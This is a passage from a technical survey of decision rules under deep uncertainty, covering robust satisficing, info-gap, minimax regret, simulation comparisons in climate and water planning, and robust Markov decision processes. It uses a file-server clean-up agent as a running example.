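A range of possible averages contains infinitely many distributions, so the agent can't count them as it could count the members of a committee. To say that an action is acceptable under "more" of them, the agent needs a way to measure the size of a group of distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that any such measure is really a probability.

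If it is, the agent has undermined its own reason for using the rule. Savage showed that an agent that assigns probabilities to the possible distributions also has ordinary probabilities for the facts. For example, if the average share is either 1 or 10 per cent and the agent gives each an equal chance, its overall average is 5.5 per cent. The agent can then maximise expected payoff, which is 45 for deleting and 54.5 for archiving. But its reason for using the rule was that it lacked the evidence for a figure like 5.5 per cent.

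Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that a probability measure applies to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. On one philosophical view of vague evidence, no single distribution in the agent's set is correct, and the correct response to the evidence is the whole set. A measure of how much of the set supports an action would then not be a probability, just as the proportion of a committee that votes for a proposal is not the probability that the proposal is true.

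Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure that this will convince people, and they note that it fits poorly with how RDM's supporters write. Those supporters often call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that a correct distribution exists. More seriously, most RDM studies count futures, not distributions, and exactly one future will happen, so Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to avoid for those studies. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta had already noted in 1972 that their own count of acceptable outcomes was equivalent to giving every outcome the same probability and scoring it 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

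The objection clearly applies to the server. When the agent scores archiving at 60 per cent, it is calculating the chance of success as if every share from 0 to 1 were equally likely. That assumption can determine what the agent does. Suppose it counts the futures in which an action's regret is at most 10. For shares from 0 to 1, waiting scores 60 per cent and archiving 57 per cent, so the agent waits. For shares from 0 to 0.2, archiving scores 83 per cent and waiting 0, so it archives. If the agent cannot justify a probability for shares above 0.2, it cannot justify the weight that counting gives them either.

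Some comparisons need no weights because one action succeeds wherever the other does, as with archiving and deleting at a requirement of 50. With the regret limit of 10, archiving succeeds for shares between about 0.03 and 0.6, and waiting succeeds for shares of 0.4 and above. Each succeeds at some shares where the other fails, so the percentages depend on the weights. A careful agent could rank actions only when one succeeds wherever the other does, and otherwise show its owner the two ranges.

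### Why good enough instead of best?

An agent could also count the futures in which each action is the best one available, and choose the action with the highest count. Martin Starr proposed this rule in the 1960s as the domain criterion, originally for sets of probability distributions. RDM's developers name it as an inspiration, but they recommend satisficing, so Mogensen and Thorstad ask what justifies the move from optimizing to satisficing.

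The term "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, who used it for searches that end at the first acceptable option. A person buying a house might take the first one that meets their needs because looking at all of them would take too long. Robust satisficing compares options that are already known, so saving search time does not justify it. Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in voting theory. They compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which voters support every candidate they find acceptable, and the domain criterion to an ordinary election, in which each voter supports one favourite.

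Ordinary elections suffer from vote-splitting. In their example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined climate policy to a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, those voters may divide evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40 per cent. The same can happen on the server. Deleting is the best action in 4 per cent of the evenly spaced futures, archiving in 46 per cent, and asking the owner and waiting in 50 per cent, so the domain criterion selects asking. Now suppose the agent can ask in two ways, one slightly better when u is below 0.75 and the other slightly better above that. Each is best in only 25 per cent of futures, so the agent archives. If it instead counts the futures in which each action yields at least 0, both ways of asking still pass in every future. This matters for software because a programmer can divide one action into many versions without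 meaning to influence the choice.

The argument works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. RDM studies usually set a limit on regret, and because regret depends on the other options, the menu effects of minimax regret can return. If the limit is 60, archiving is acceptable in every future and waiting in 97 per cent. When the agent can also restore an old backup, for a payoff of −900 + 1000u, the scores fall to 93 per cent for archiving and 94 per cent for waiting, so the agent switches from archiving to waiting. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision makers want to avoid strategies that will look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad consider protection against menu effects more important. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero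 regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

Even with a fixed standard, robust satisficing can select an unsafe action. If the server agent can wipe the whole disk, for a payoff of 1010 − 2000u, wiping meets a requirement of 50 in 48 per cent of futures, while archiving meets it in only 10 per cent. The rule therefore selects wiping, which loses 990 if somebody needs everything. Info-gap robustness, which also ignores the size of a failure, made the same choice.

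The catastrophe argument suggests that the threshold is better set at the worst result the owner could tolerate than at the result the owner hopes for. If that is −50, archiving, waiting and checking a sample never fall below it, but deleting and wiping can. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition and using other grounds to choose among the actions that meet it. The agent could then use its estimate to choose, and would check a sample, or archive if it had no reliable way to check. This is the most convincing form of the norm for a cautious agent. The agent does not need to count futures when some action passes in all of them, but its choice still depends on the range of futures considered and on somebody setting the threshold.

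Mogensen and Thorstad do not claim to show that approval voting is the best model. Other voting methods also improve on ordinary elections, and some of them need no threshold. They regard this as the main obstacle to justifying satisficing in this way.

### A heuristic instead of a standard

Thorstad avoids part of this dispute in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness (what makes an action right) from a decision procedure (a way of working out what to do). Thorstad argues that RDM, info-gap and similar methods are decision procedures, specifically heuristics, which save effort by leaving out some relevant information.

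Thorstad's evidence is that these methods have four features typical of heuristics. A decision maker using them ignores information that does not help with the choice at hand, draws only some of the conclusions that the available information supports, and combines the search for options with the choice between them. The methods also include detailed advice on how to build the model. There would be no reason for a criterion of rightness to leave out relevant facts or to include advice to consult experts.

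On this view, a person can accept expected payoff as the standard for a good decision and still use RDM to reach one. Someone who calculated the expected value of every kindness to their family would probably treat them worse than someone who acted out of love. Similarly, under deep uncertainty a full probability model may take too much effort to build, and may overfit scarce data and predict badly. Thorstad also answers the complaint that these methods only repackage old rules such as maximin. The final choice rules may be old, but much of the novelty is in the steps before the choice.

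This makes the hidden-probability objection less serious, since a heuristic may use a rough equal weighting if the decisions turn out well. But RDM's supporters then have to show that the decisions do turn out well in the settings where it is used. Thorstad recommends the methods for institutions, which have the resources for elaborate modelling, deliberate in groups and face high stakes. One example is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which used ideas from these methods to plan London's flood defences for a century. A software agent may have the computing power, but it often decides alone, within seconds, and about matters too small to justify thousands of simulations. A developer could run the full procedure once, while designing the agent, and give it the resulting rule, such as checking a sample before any large deletion.

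Heuristics also need a record of success in the setting where people use them. Mogensen and Thorstad note that heuristics for long-term policy cannot have one yet, because the results take decades to appear. The results of a file clean-up appear much sooner, so a developer could compare how well different rules handle ordinary mistakes. The developer would still have to simulate the rare large losses.

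## Simulation studies that ran several methods on one problem

Planners have run these methods on the same simulated problem and compared their recommendations, mostly for pollution, climate policy or water supply. These comparisons test whether the choice of method still matters in problems with many more unknowns than the server example.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares maximising expected utility, the precautionary principle and three robustness rules in a model of a town beside a clear lake. Economic growth sends phosphorus into the water, and above some unknown concentration the lake turns cloudy, possibly for good. One robustness rule gives up some performance to depend less on assumptions, another satisfices over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open.

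ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise, rebuilds the model in code. If the concentration this year is X, next year's is

0.2X + b + L, plus a further 0.25 if X has reached the threshold.

Here b is the natural inflow, which averages 0.1, and L is the town's pollution. A fifth of the phosphorus stays in the lake from one year to the next, and a cloudy lake recycles an extra 0.25. The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution it allows and loses 10 for each year of cloudy water. It also loses a little when it cuts pollution.

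Under steady pollution L, a clear lake settles at a concentration of (0.1 + L)/0.8, so the town must keep L below 0.8T − 0.1 to stay below a threshold T on average. The town's best estimate of T is 0.8, which would allow pollution of up to 0.54. If T is really 0.3, the limit is 0.14, and exceeding it does permanent damage because a cloudy lake settles at about 0.44, above the threshold, even with no pollution.

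Strategy A is best if the town fully trusts its evidence. It starts with pollution of 0.31, which takes the lake past 0.3 immediately in an average year. Strategy G starts at 0.01, never adds more than 0.01 a year, and keeps about twice the safety margin.

| True threshold | Payoff of A | Payoff of G | Regret of A | Regret of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 0 | 8.0 |

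The payoffs are discounted totals over 100 years, averaged over 100 runs. Maximin and minimax regret both select G from this table. If these two thresholds were the only possibilities, A would have the higher expected payoff only when the chance of the low threshold was below about 2.6 per cent. The figures are approximate because the course's author could not fully reproduce the published results and estimated G's settings from a graph. Moderate errors would not change the choice, however, because A's largest regret is more than 30 times G's.

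Lempert and Collins found that the three robustness rules identified similar strategies as the most robust. Rules can easily agree on the lake problem because one outcome is far worse than all the others and the town may be unable to undo it, so any rule that gives this outcome much weight will favour slow growth.

They also concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. A town that could choose only between strategy A and no growth would have no cautious way to grow. The condition about options also matters for software agents. An agent that can only delete files or leave them alone gains little from a better decision rule until it can also archive them.

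### Emission policies in 2,662 futures

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compared info-gap and RDM directly. The team included people who had worked with each method. They evaluated paths for greenhouse gas emissions in DICE, a model of the trade-off between the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from climate change, which they modified to include a possible shutdown of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards.

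McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, explain how they built the futures for this model. They varied four things:

- how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide
- how fast the economy's carbon intensity changes at first
- how much damage a shutdown of the currents would do
- whether the currents are sensitive to warming at all.

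They took eleven equally likely values for each of the first three and two for the last, giving 2,662 combinations.

Hall and colleagues found that info-gap and RDM led to "similar but not identical" policy recommendations. They also report that the methods differ in the order of their analyses, in how they treat gains and losses, and in how they handle imprecise probabilities.

Sniedovich criticised the submitted manuscript in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. The manuscript compared only four strategies, so a computer could easily have checked each one in all 2,662 futures, and Sniedovich asked why anybody would then use a local method. This is a good reason not to use info-gap for the decision itself, but the study was meant to show what each method would recommend. Sniedovich's other complaint, that the manuscript did not give the payoffs, is harder to answer. The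 first author replied that a computer program reported elsewhere had generated them, but a spreadsheet with 10,648 numbers would have let readers check the result.

The manuscript also stated that neither method strictly ranks the options, because both summarise trade-offs for people to judge. Sniedovich replied with quotations in which Ben-Haim and others tell the decision maker to choose the most robust option. If the manuscript is right and people made the final judgement in both analyses, similar recommendations do not show that two unattended AI agents, one using each method, would choose the same option.

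### The price of robustness

McInerney and colleagues used the same 2,662 futures to measure how much expected performance a planner gives up for protection against bad outcomes. They did not test info-gap or minimax regret. Instead, they compared maximising expected utility with two rules from finance. The first, called "limited degree of confidence", maximises

β × (average utility over all futures) + (1 − β) × (average utility over the worst 1 per cent).

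The weight β, which runs from 0 to 1, represents the planner's confidence in the probabilities. The second rule, "safety first", maximises expected utility provided that the worst 1 per cent of futures average at least a chosen limit. This resembles an agent using robust satisficing to rule out actions, then using its estimate to choose among those that remain.

The study averaged the worst 1 per cent of futures, about 27, rather than using the single worst one, because some of the distributions had long tails. With more samples, the worst case kept getting worse and the maximin policy changed with it. An agent that applied maximin to its own simulations would have the same problem. More computing time could make it more cautious even if it had learned nothing new about the world.

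The choice of rule strongly affected policy. Maximising expected utility led to emission cuts of about 15 per cent in 2015, rising to 40 per cent in 2100. With β at 0, so that only the worst 1 per cent counted, the cuts rose from just over 20 per cent to about 80 per cent over the same period.

McInerney and colleagues measured utility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 and 100 are the worst and best results with no emission cuts. Moving from the least cautious rule to the most cautious lowered expected utility by only about 3 points and raised the average of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes by more than 10. Most of the loss came at the most cautious end, where a small further improvement in the worst cases came with a relatively large drop in expected utility. They suggest a planner might prefer to stop just before this drop.

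The decision rule also affected how useful new information was. In one version, the planner learned in 2075 whether the ocean currents were sensitive to warming. This hardly changed the policy of a planner who maximised expected utility, because the currents had little influence on it. It also made little difference to a planner who considered only the worst 1 per cent of futures, because the climate in those futures responds so strongly to carbon dioxide that large cuts are necessary either way. A planner who used the safety-first rule with an intermediate limit cut emissions more after bad news and less after good news. The information was worth about 20 per cent of the world's 2005 economic output to this planner, or roughly $12 trillion.

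The planner ignored useful information when it was extremely cautious, as in Savage's ladder example, but also when it was not cautious enough. A designer who wants an agent to ask questions should therefore check that the answers can change what the agent does.

These results depend on probabilities, because the 2,662 futures are equally likely by construction and both finance rules use averages over them. McInerney and colleagues chose several of the distributions subjectively and describe their four unknowns as a small subset of those that matter. The small loss from choosing a robust strategy is therefore a finding about this model, and an agent under deep uncertainty could not calculate its own loss in the same way.

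More recent work shows that caution can also favour less action. In the climate-economy model in KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), aversion to ambiguity about the climate's response or about economic damage leads to larger emission cuts, but aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions leads to smaller ones. An agent on the server faces a similar conflict. If it is cautious about which files people need, it will avoid deleting them, but if a full disk would crash the server, caution about how fast the disk is filling up may lead it to delete them at once. Whichever of the three methods the agent uses, its designer still has to decide which unknowns it should be cautious about.

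### Water plans in southern England

Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013) applied RDM and info-gap to water planning for London. According to Roach and colleagues, the two methods selected different plans as the best. They also cite the climate study by Hall and colleagues as a case where the methods led to different choices, although Hall and colleagues describe the recommendations as similar.

Matrosov and colleagues also found a weakness in a common way of applying info-gap. If analysts make all the unknowns worse together, in equal steps, they never examine many possible combinations, such as a dry climate with low demand for water. Roach and colleagues designed a version of info-gap that examines these combinations, and compared it with a global method called robust optimisation.

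The study simulated the Sussex North water zone in south-east England over 50 years. It combined 72 river-flow scenarios with 4 demand scenarios to make 288 futures. A plan's risk score in each future was the proportion of days with a water deficit multiplied by the total volume of the deficits. Over the previous 50 years, the existing system would have had deficits on 20 of 18,263 days, totalling 388 million litres, which gives a score of 0.425. Customers had accepted that level of service, so a plan passed in any future where its score was 0.425 or lower.

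The global method scored each plan by the proportion of the 288 futures in which it passed. This is a common RDM score, but the study did not include the rest of the RDM procedure. Info-gap requires a measure of how far each future is from the estimate, and there is no obvious distance between two 50-year sequences of river flows. Roach and colleagues therefore ranked the futures by how badly the existing system would perform in them. They started from the middle of the ranking and moved outwards to neighbouring futures as long as the plan kept passing. Ordinary info-gap stops at the first failure, but this version continued in any other direction where the plan still passed. The plan's score was the proportion of all 288 futures that the search reached and in which the plan passed.

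At every level of robustness, the cheapest plans under info-gap cost more than those under the global method. Info-gap needed more than £60 million to reach a robustness of just 2 per cent. Roach and colleagues attribute this partly to "blocking". Suppose one future has its worst drought early and a second has a worse overall score but a later drought. A plan that adds water late may fail in the first future and pass in the second. Info-gap stops at the first future, so it misses the success in the second that the global method counts.

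Part of the cost difference follows from how the two methods define their scores, so it does not show that info-gap wastes money. Info-gap counts only the successes its search can reach, so a plan's info-gap score can never be higher than its global score. If both methods searched all possible plans, the cheapest plan with an info-gap score of 60 per cent would therefore cost at least as much as the cheapest plan with a global score of 60 per cent. The searches also differed. An algorithm improved the global method's plans over 500 generations, while info-gap had to choose from 28,000 random plans, although Roach and colleagues think this mattered less than they had expected.

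The extra cost paid for a different mix of schemes. Among the plans with scores above 60 per cent, those from info-gap often included a large reservoir at the start, costing £47.8 million to build. Those from the global method more often started with a £36.7 million scheme to reuse waste water and added smaller sources later. All of these plans, from both methods, included a new extraction point on the river Arun and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir. The water company's own plan also included the extraction point and the pipeline, but it added less water in the early years than either method recommended.

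Roach and colleagues also tested how much info-gap depends on its starting point. Starting from a milder or more severe future made little difference to the plans, especially at robustness levels above 50 per cent, because a search that covers most of the futures will include all three starting points. This is some evidence against Sniedovich's concern about bad estimates, but only for plans that succeed over a large range. The two disk plans fail much closer to the estimate, and in that case the starting point did change the choice. Roach and colleagues warn that their result may reflect the simplicity of their case.

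In another water-planning study, Herman and colleagues (2015) compared four robustness measures, two based on regret and two on satisficing. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) recount in *Robustness Metrics* that the choice of measure could significantly change which plan looked best, although the two regret measures tended to agree.

### Three steps in measuring robustness

McPhail and colleagues offer an explanation for results like these by dividing the calculation of robustness into three steps. The first transforms the payoffs, for example into regrets or passes and failures. The second selects the futures to use, such as only the worst one or all of them. The third summarises the selected numbers as a single score.

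Maximin and minimax regret both score each action on a single future, so neither has to combine results across futures. They differ in that minimax regret first converts the payoffs to regrets. When RDM counts futures, it records whether an action passes or fails in each one and then calculates the fraction of all futures in which it passes.

Info-gap fits the account less well. It also uses passes and failures, but it takes futures in order of their distance from the estimate, stops at the nearest failure, and reports the distance to it. The other measures don't use the distance between futures. The table applies the steps to archiving in the server example, with a requirement of 50 for measures that use one. The first three scores use the five shares from the original payoff table, and info-gap uses the full range.

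| Measure | Transform payoffs | Select futures | Summarise | Score for Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No change | Worst payoff | Nothing to combine | −40 |
| Minimax regret | Regret | Largest regret | Nothing to combine | 50 |
| RDM, counting futures | Pass or fail | All | Average | 60% |
| Info-gap | Pass or fail | Outwards from the estimate to the nearest failure | Distance | 0.08 |

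McPhail and colleagues exclude info-gap from their analysis. They repeat Sniedovich's argument that it is unsuited to deep uncertainty because it is local, and they object that it makes uncertainty grow at the same rate for every factor. That objection applies to many info-gap studies but not to the theory itself, because an envelope set can give each factor its own weight.

They also use the steps to match measures to problems. If a city must not run out of water, a pass-or-fail measure is suitable. If the main concern is overspending on infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary, regret is more suitable. The more serious a failure would be, the more extreme the selected futures should be. For the server, this advice suggests using two measures for one decision, a pass-or-fail test for irreversible losses and a regret measure for wasted disk space.

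Their scale of risk aversion is less convincing. It gives minimax regret the same top rating as maximin because both use a single extreme future. But when the possible gain was large enough, minimax regret selected deletion, while maximin still selected waiting. The first step caused that difference, so the futures a rule selects are not enough to show how cautious it is.

### How often the measures agree

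McPhail and colleagues then tested the measures on three water problems. For southern Adelaide in Australia, they compared 72 plans for new water sources in 125 futures. For Lake Como in Italy, they compared 19 ways of controlling the lake's outflow in 28 futures, scoring flood prevention and irrigation separately. For the Waas, an imaginary river based on a branch of the Rhine, they compared 11 flood protection plans in 3,000 futures, scoring damage and deaths separately.

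The study calculated how often each pair of measures ranked two plans in the same order. The table shows some of the results. "Average payoff" gives every future equal weight, and "best payoff" uses only the most favourable one. "Undesirable deviations" adds up how far a plan falls below its own median in the worse half of the futures.

| Measures compared | Adelaide | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, deaths |
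|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and maximin | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Minimax regret and average payoff | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and average payoff | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and best payoff | 92% | 50% | 78% | 96% | 71% |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

Minimax regret nearly always ranked plans in the same order as the average payoff, even though minimax regret uses no probabilities and the average treats every future as equally likely. Maximin usually agreed with both, except in Adelaide, where many plans failed to meet demand in any year of their worst future. Maximin scored them all zero, and these ties largely explain the low agreement. An agent using maximin would have the same difficulty if every available action could end in the same disaster, and it would need another rule to choose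 among them.

McPhail and colleagues conclude that two measures tend to agree when their three steps are similar, and that the third step, the summary, usually matters most. Agreement also depends on the plans being compared. If one plan is better than another in every future, all these payoff and regret measures should favour it, but if each does better in some futures, the choice of measure can determine which one ranks higher.

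For Lake Como, minimax regret and undesirable deviations ranked the same 19 policies almost identically for flooding and almost in reverse for irrigation. Climate projections for the region consistently show less water in summer, but the timing varies between futures, so the policies' irrigation results are uneven. Undesirable deviations are measured from a plan's own median, so a plan with consistent results scores well even if those results are bad. In the server example, waiting has no undesirable deviations because its payoff is always 10, and it would still have none if the payoff were always −500.

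Two methods can agree on most pairs and still lead to different final choices. In the original server problem, maximin ranks waiting first, then archiving, then deleting. Minimax regret ranks archiving first, then waiting, then deleting. They agree on two of the three pairs, or 67 per cent, but lead the agent to different actions. In Adelaide, the 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so even 95 per cent agreement leaves about 128 pairs ranked differently, and one of them could include the best plan.

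The plans had also been preselected, because earlier studies had used optimisation algorithms to find good ones for all three problems. A software agent's possible actions might not be screened this way and might include wiping the disk, which changed the choice under minimax regret and was the choice under info-gap. The agreement rates also leave out info-gap and the method of counting passes, so they do not show how often the three candidates would agree.

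An agent that doesn't know which rule is right could calculate several and act only when they all select the same action. On the server, at a requirement of 50, maximin selects waiting, while minimax regret and info-gap select archiving. The agent would therefore ask its owner, but it could also report that none of the three rules selects deletion. This check takes little computation, but if the uncertainty set were wide, maximin would often differ from the other rules and the agent would have to ask often.

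### The limits of comparing rules inside a model

Simulation studies can show whether the choice of rule changes a decision and which features of a problem make the difference, but not how often this happens in general, because the researchers did not pick their problems at random. Most of the problems involve large public investments, with options that specialists prepared in advance.

Deciding which rule is better is harder, because the answer depends on how the results are scored. In the server example, with shares from 0 to 1, waiting does better when the score is the lowest payoff and archiving does better when it is the largest regret, so each rule does best on its own measure. The choice of score also partly explains the finding by Roach and colleagues that info-gap plans cost more for a given robustness score.

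The same model also generates the futures and calculates how well each plan does in them. If it leaves out an important mechanism, every rule is tested without it, and a plan can pass in all 2,662 futures and still fail in reality. In *Climate Policies Under Climate Model Uncertainty*, Rezai and van der Ploeg compare the climate components of DICE and two other models, FUND and PAGE, and find that the best policy depends crucially on which model the analyst uses.

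The choice of economic model can affect the recommended policy as much as the choice of decision rule. In *Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty*, Römer, Huang and Römer (2025) built economic models that reflect the range of temperature projections from large climate models. Maximising expected utility in these models led to full decarbonisation from 2075 onwards. In the DICE version used by McInerney and colleagues, the same rule cut emissions by only 40 per cent in 2100, and even the most cautious rule did not reach 100 per cent until about 2135. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of this difference, but the gap between their expected-utility policies is larger than the gap between the rules within the DICE study.

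People also supplied much of the judgement in these studies. Roach and colleagues chose the acceptable level of water risk from historical records, and McInerney and colleagues chose the limit in their intermediate safety-first policy. The results therefore depend on the analysts' choices as well as the method. None of these studies tested an agent that set its own limits, and such an agent could do worse with the same method.

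The developer of a file-management agent can avoid some of these limits by having the agent choose actions using its own world model, then scoring those actions on copies of real servers. On such a copy, a delete command that follows a link destroys the linked files even if the agent's model does not include links.

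## Planning theory: the three ideas for agents that act over many steps

So far the server agent has made a single choice, but most software agents act in a sequence. For example, an agent might scan a folder, move some files, check for complaints, and then continue. Planning theory usually describes such an agent with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each possible next state after an action, and a reward for each step. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. The policy's return is the total reward the agent collects, with later rewards given less weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

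An uncertain MDP is a set of MDPs, any of which might be the true one. They share states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities and sometimes in their rewards. The set corresponds to the range of possible shares in the one-step problem.

### Maximin over many steps

A robust MDP applies maximin to this set. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst model. If the uncertainty about each action in each state is independent of all the rest, the best return the agent can guarantee from state s is

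V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × [min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of the average of V(s′) under P] }.

The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a), and 𝒫(s, a) contains the possible distributions of the next state s′. This robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum, which selects the worst distribution after each action. To solve it, the agent starts with any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state until the values converge.

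*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) lets the true distribution differ from the estimated one by at most ρ. When an action has two possible outcomes, Nature can move up to ρ of the probability from the better one to the worse one. In the earlier case, the chance that somebody needs all the files was 2 per cent, and with a ρ of 0.05 it could be as high as 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, the value of deleting falls from 80 to 30 and the value of archiving from 58 to 53. In a longer task, Nature can make the same shift at every step.

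Their algorithm plans only from the agent's current state, by sampling possible next states from the estimated model and calculating how much the worst shift would reduce the return. On two test problems with a faulty model, it substantially reduced catastrophic failures compared with the ordinary version. They also prove that it can get as close as the designer likes to the best guaranteed return, and that the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states. But with three actions, γ at 0.9 and ρ at 0.1, coming within 3 per cent of the largest possible return requires about 1.7 billion samples for each action at every point of a search 22 steps deep, so a practical agent has to use far fewer samples than the proof assumes.

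### Rectangularity and its cost

Researchers call the independence assumption rectangularity. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, Nature chooses separately for every action in every state. In an s-rectangular set, the uncertainties about different actions in the same state may be linked, but different states remain independent.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how hard the problem can be for general uncertainty sets. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which leads to a reward of 1 and which leads to nothing. If its choice can depend only on its current state, it can do no better than toss a coin every time, which guarantees a return of about 2.4 when γ is 0.9. If it tosses a coin once, remembers the result and then keeps to the good action, it guarantees about 4.3. The best policy may therefore depend on everything the agent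 has seen. Even computing the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Rectangularity removes these difficulties by discarding information. An (s,a)-rectangular set cannot encode the fact that exactly one of the two actions is good. It must also include the case where both are bad, so the agent's guaranteed return falls to zero.

The same thing can happen on the server. Suppose the agent handles three folders in turn and can archive each one or wait. It knows that people need everything in one folder and nothing in the other two, but it doesn't know which folder they need. Archiving all three yields 60 + 60 − 40 = 80, whichever folder people need, and waiting on all three yields 30. A rectangular set treats each folder separately, so it includes the impossible case in which people need all three and archiving loses 120, and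 the agent therefore waits every time.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) makes the related objection that planning a drone's flight as if the wind always blew in the worst direction is too conservative, because the wind does not respond to the plan. The paper addresses one consequence of such planning, which is that a maximin agent has no preference between policies with the same worst case. For example, if one action is always twice as likely as another to lead to a reward, but both probabilities could be zero, the two actions have the same worst case, even though the first is better whenever the probabilities are above zero.

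A policy is "best-effort" if no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. Abate and colleagues prove that, for s-rectangular sets, some policy is always both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. To find one, their algorithm starts with the policies that are optimal in the worst case and keeps those with the highest return under the most favourable model. If several remain, it compares how quickly their returns change as the model moves away from either extreme.

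They tested this on a grid of 100 states where an agent could make each move in two ways. The first way had a fixed chance of slipping, and the second had a chance that was no higher and possibly lower. PRISM, a standard planning tool, selected the second way in 22 per cent of states when the program listed it last and in 90 per cent when it was listed first. Adding the best-case step raised the share to 100 per cent. The step roughly doubled the running time, from 2 seconds to 4, but added only about a tenth on a grid of 10,000 states.

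This improvement takes little extra computation, but it only breaks exact ties. The agent with three folders would still wait, because waiting guarantees 10 per folder and archiving does not. Abate and colleagues leave the case of nearly tied policies to future work.

### Regret does not add up step by step

In an uncertain MDP, the regret of a policy under a model M is the return of the best policy for M minus the return of the given policy, both measured under M. A minimax regret agent selects the policy whose largest regret over all possible models is smallest.

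With the three folders, an agent that knew which one people needed would wait on that folder and archive the others, for a return of 130. Archiving all three therefore has a regret of 50, and waiting on all three has a regret of 100, so the agent archives all three. If it instead adds up the largest regret for each folder, both plans score 150, because either action has a largest regret of 50 per folder, and the agent cannot choose between them. This sum allows a different model for each folder, but regret compares two policies under the same model throughout.

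Making the folders independent would solve the problem in this example, but rectangularity does not solve it in general. The agent's policy and the best policy for the model may pass through the same uncertain step by different routes. A transition that hurts the agent can then also hurt the other policy, so Nature has to balance the two effects. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one unknown probability x, in which the gap between two policies is x(1 − x)/(4 − x). The gap is zero at both ends of the range and largest when x is about 0.54, so an agent that checked only the extreme models would miss it. In the one-step server problem, by contrast, the largest regret was always at one end of the range.

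Engelen and colleagues prove that finding the policy that minimizes maximum regret is NP-hard even with (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty, where maximin is tractable. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is also NP-hard for a finite list of models. The proof converts a logic problem into an uncertain MDP with one model for each condition, so that a zero-regret policy exists only if some assignment satisfies all the conditions.

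Planners have therefore relied mostly on approximations. In 2013 Ahmed and colleagues published an exact formulation that is slow on large problems. In 2021 Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes adapted value iteration to minimax regret, with approximations that plan several steps at a time when uncertainties depend on each other. Lutz and colleagues compared these methods with their own exact search, KAPS, and gave each method five minutes per problem. The table shows the largest regret of the policies that some of the methods found.

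| Problem | Best policy for any one model | Rigter's method, three steps at a time | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster rescue, 32 states | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Cliff walking, 35 states | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Taxi, 501 states | 21.3 | 38.9 | 12.5 |
| Maintenance, 501 states | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 |

KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 of 13 problems and proved its answer was the best possible on 9. These problems had at most 20 models and about 500 states, far fewer than a real file server would need. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate regret instead of calculating it.

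Lutz and colleagues also studied designers who can prepare several policies and choose among them once they know the true model. Moving from one policy to two gave the largest improvement, and on two problems it eliminated regret. For the server, this might mean writing one clean-up policy for test machines and another for machines with business records, then asking the owner which kind this is, though the result does not apply if nobody knows.

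### Requirements and targets

In research on learning agents, the closest relative of info-gap is a form of robust satisficing in which the designer sets a target. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses a setting x. An adversary then shifts the setting by some amount δ, and the agent receives f(x + δ), where f is an unknown function. The agent wants at least a target τ. The critical radius of x is

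ε_τ(x) = max { ε : f(x + δ) ≥ τ for every shift δ of size at most ε }.

This has the same form as info-gap robustness, which is the largest error in an estimate at which the requirement still holds. The target corresponds to the requirement, and the shift corresponds to the error. But the shift changes what the agent does, whereas the info-gap error is in what the agent believes about the world.

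Saday and colleagues also use fragility, which here is the smallest k for which f(x + δ) never falls below τ − k × (size of δ), however large the shift. They connect the two measures by replacing the last term with [k × (size of δ)]^p. When p is 1, this is ordinary fragility, and as p increases, the preferred action approaches the one with the largest critical radius. On the server with a requirement of 57, archiving had lower fragility and deleting had higher info-gap robustness. Under the combined formula, the agent archives when p is 1, 2 or 3 and deletes when p is 4 or more. A designer who chooses a high p therefore discounts large errors.

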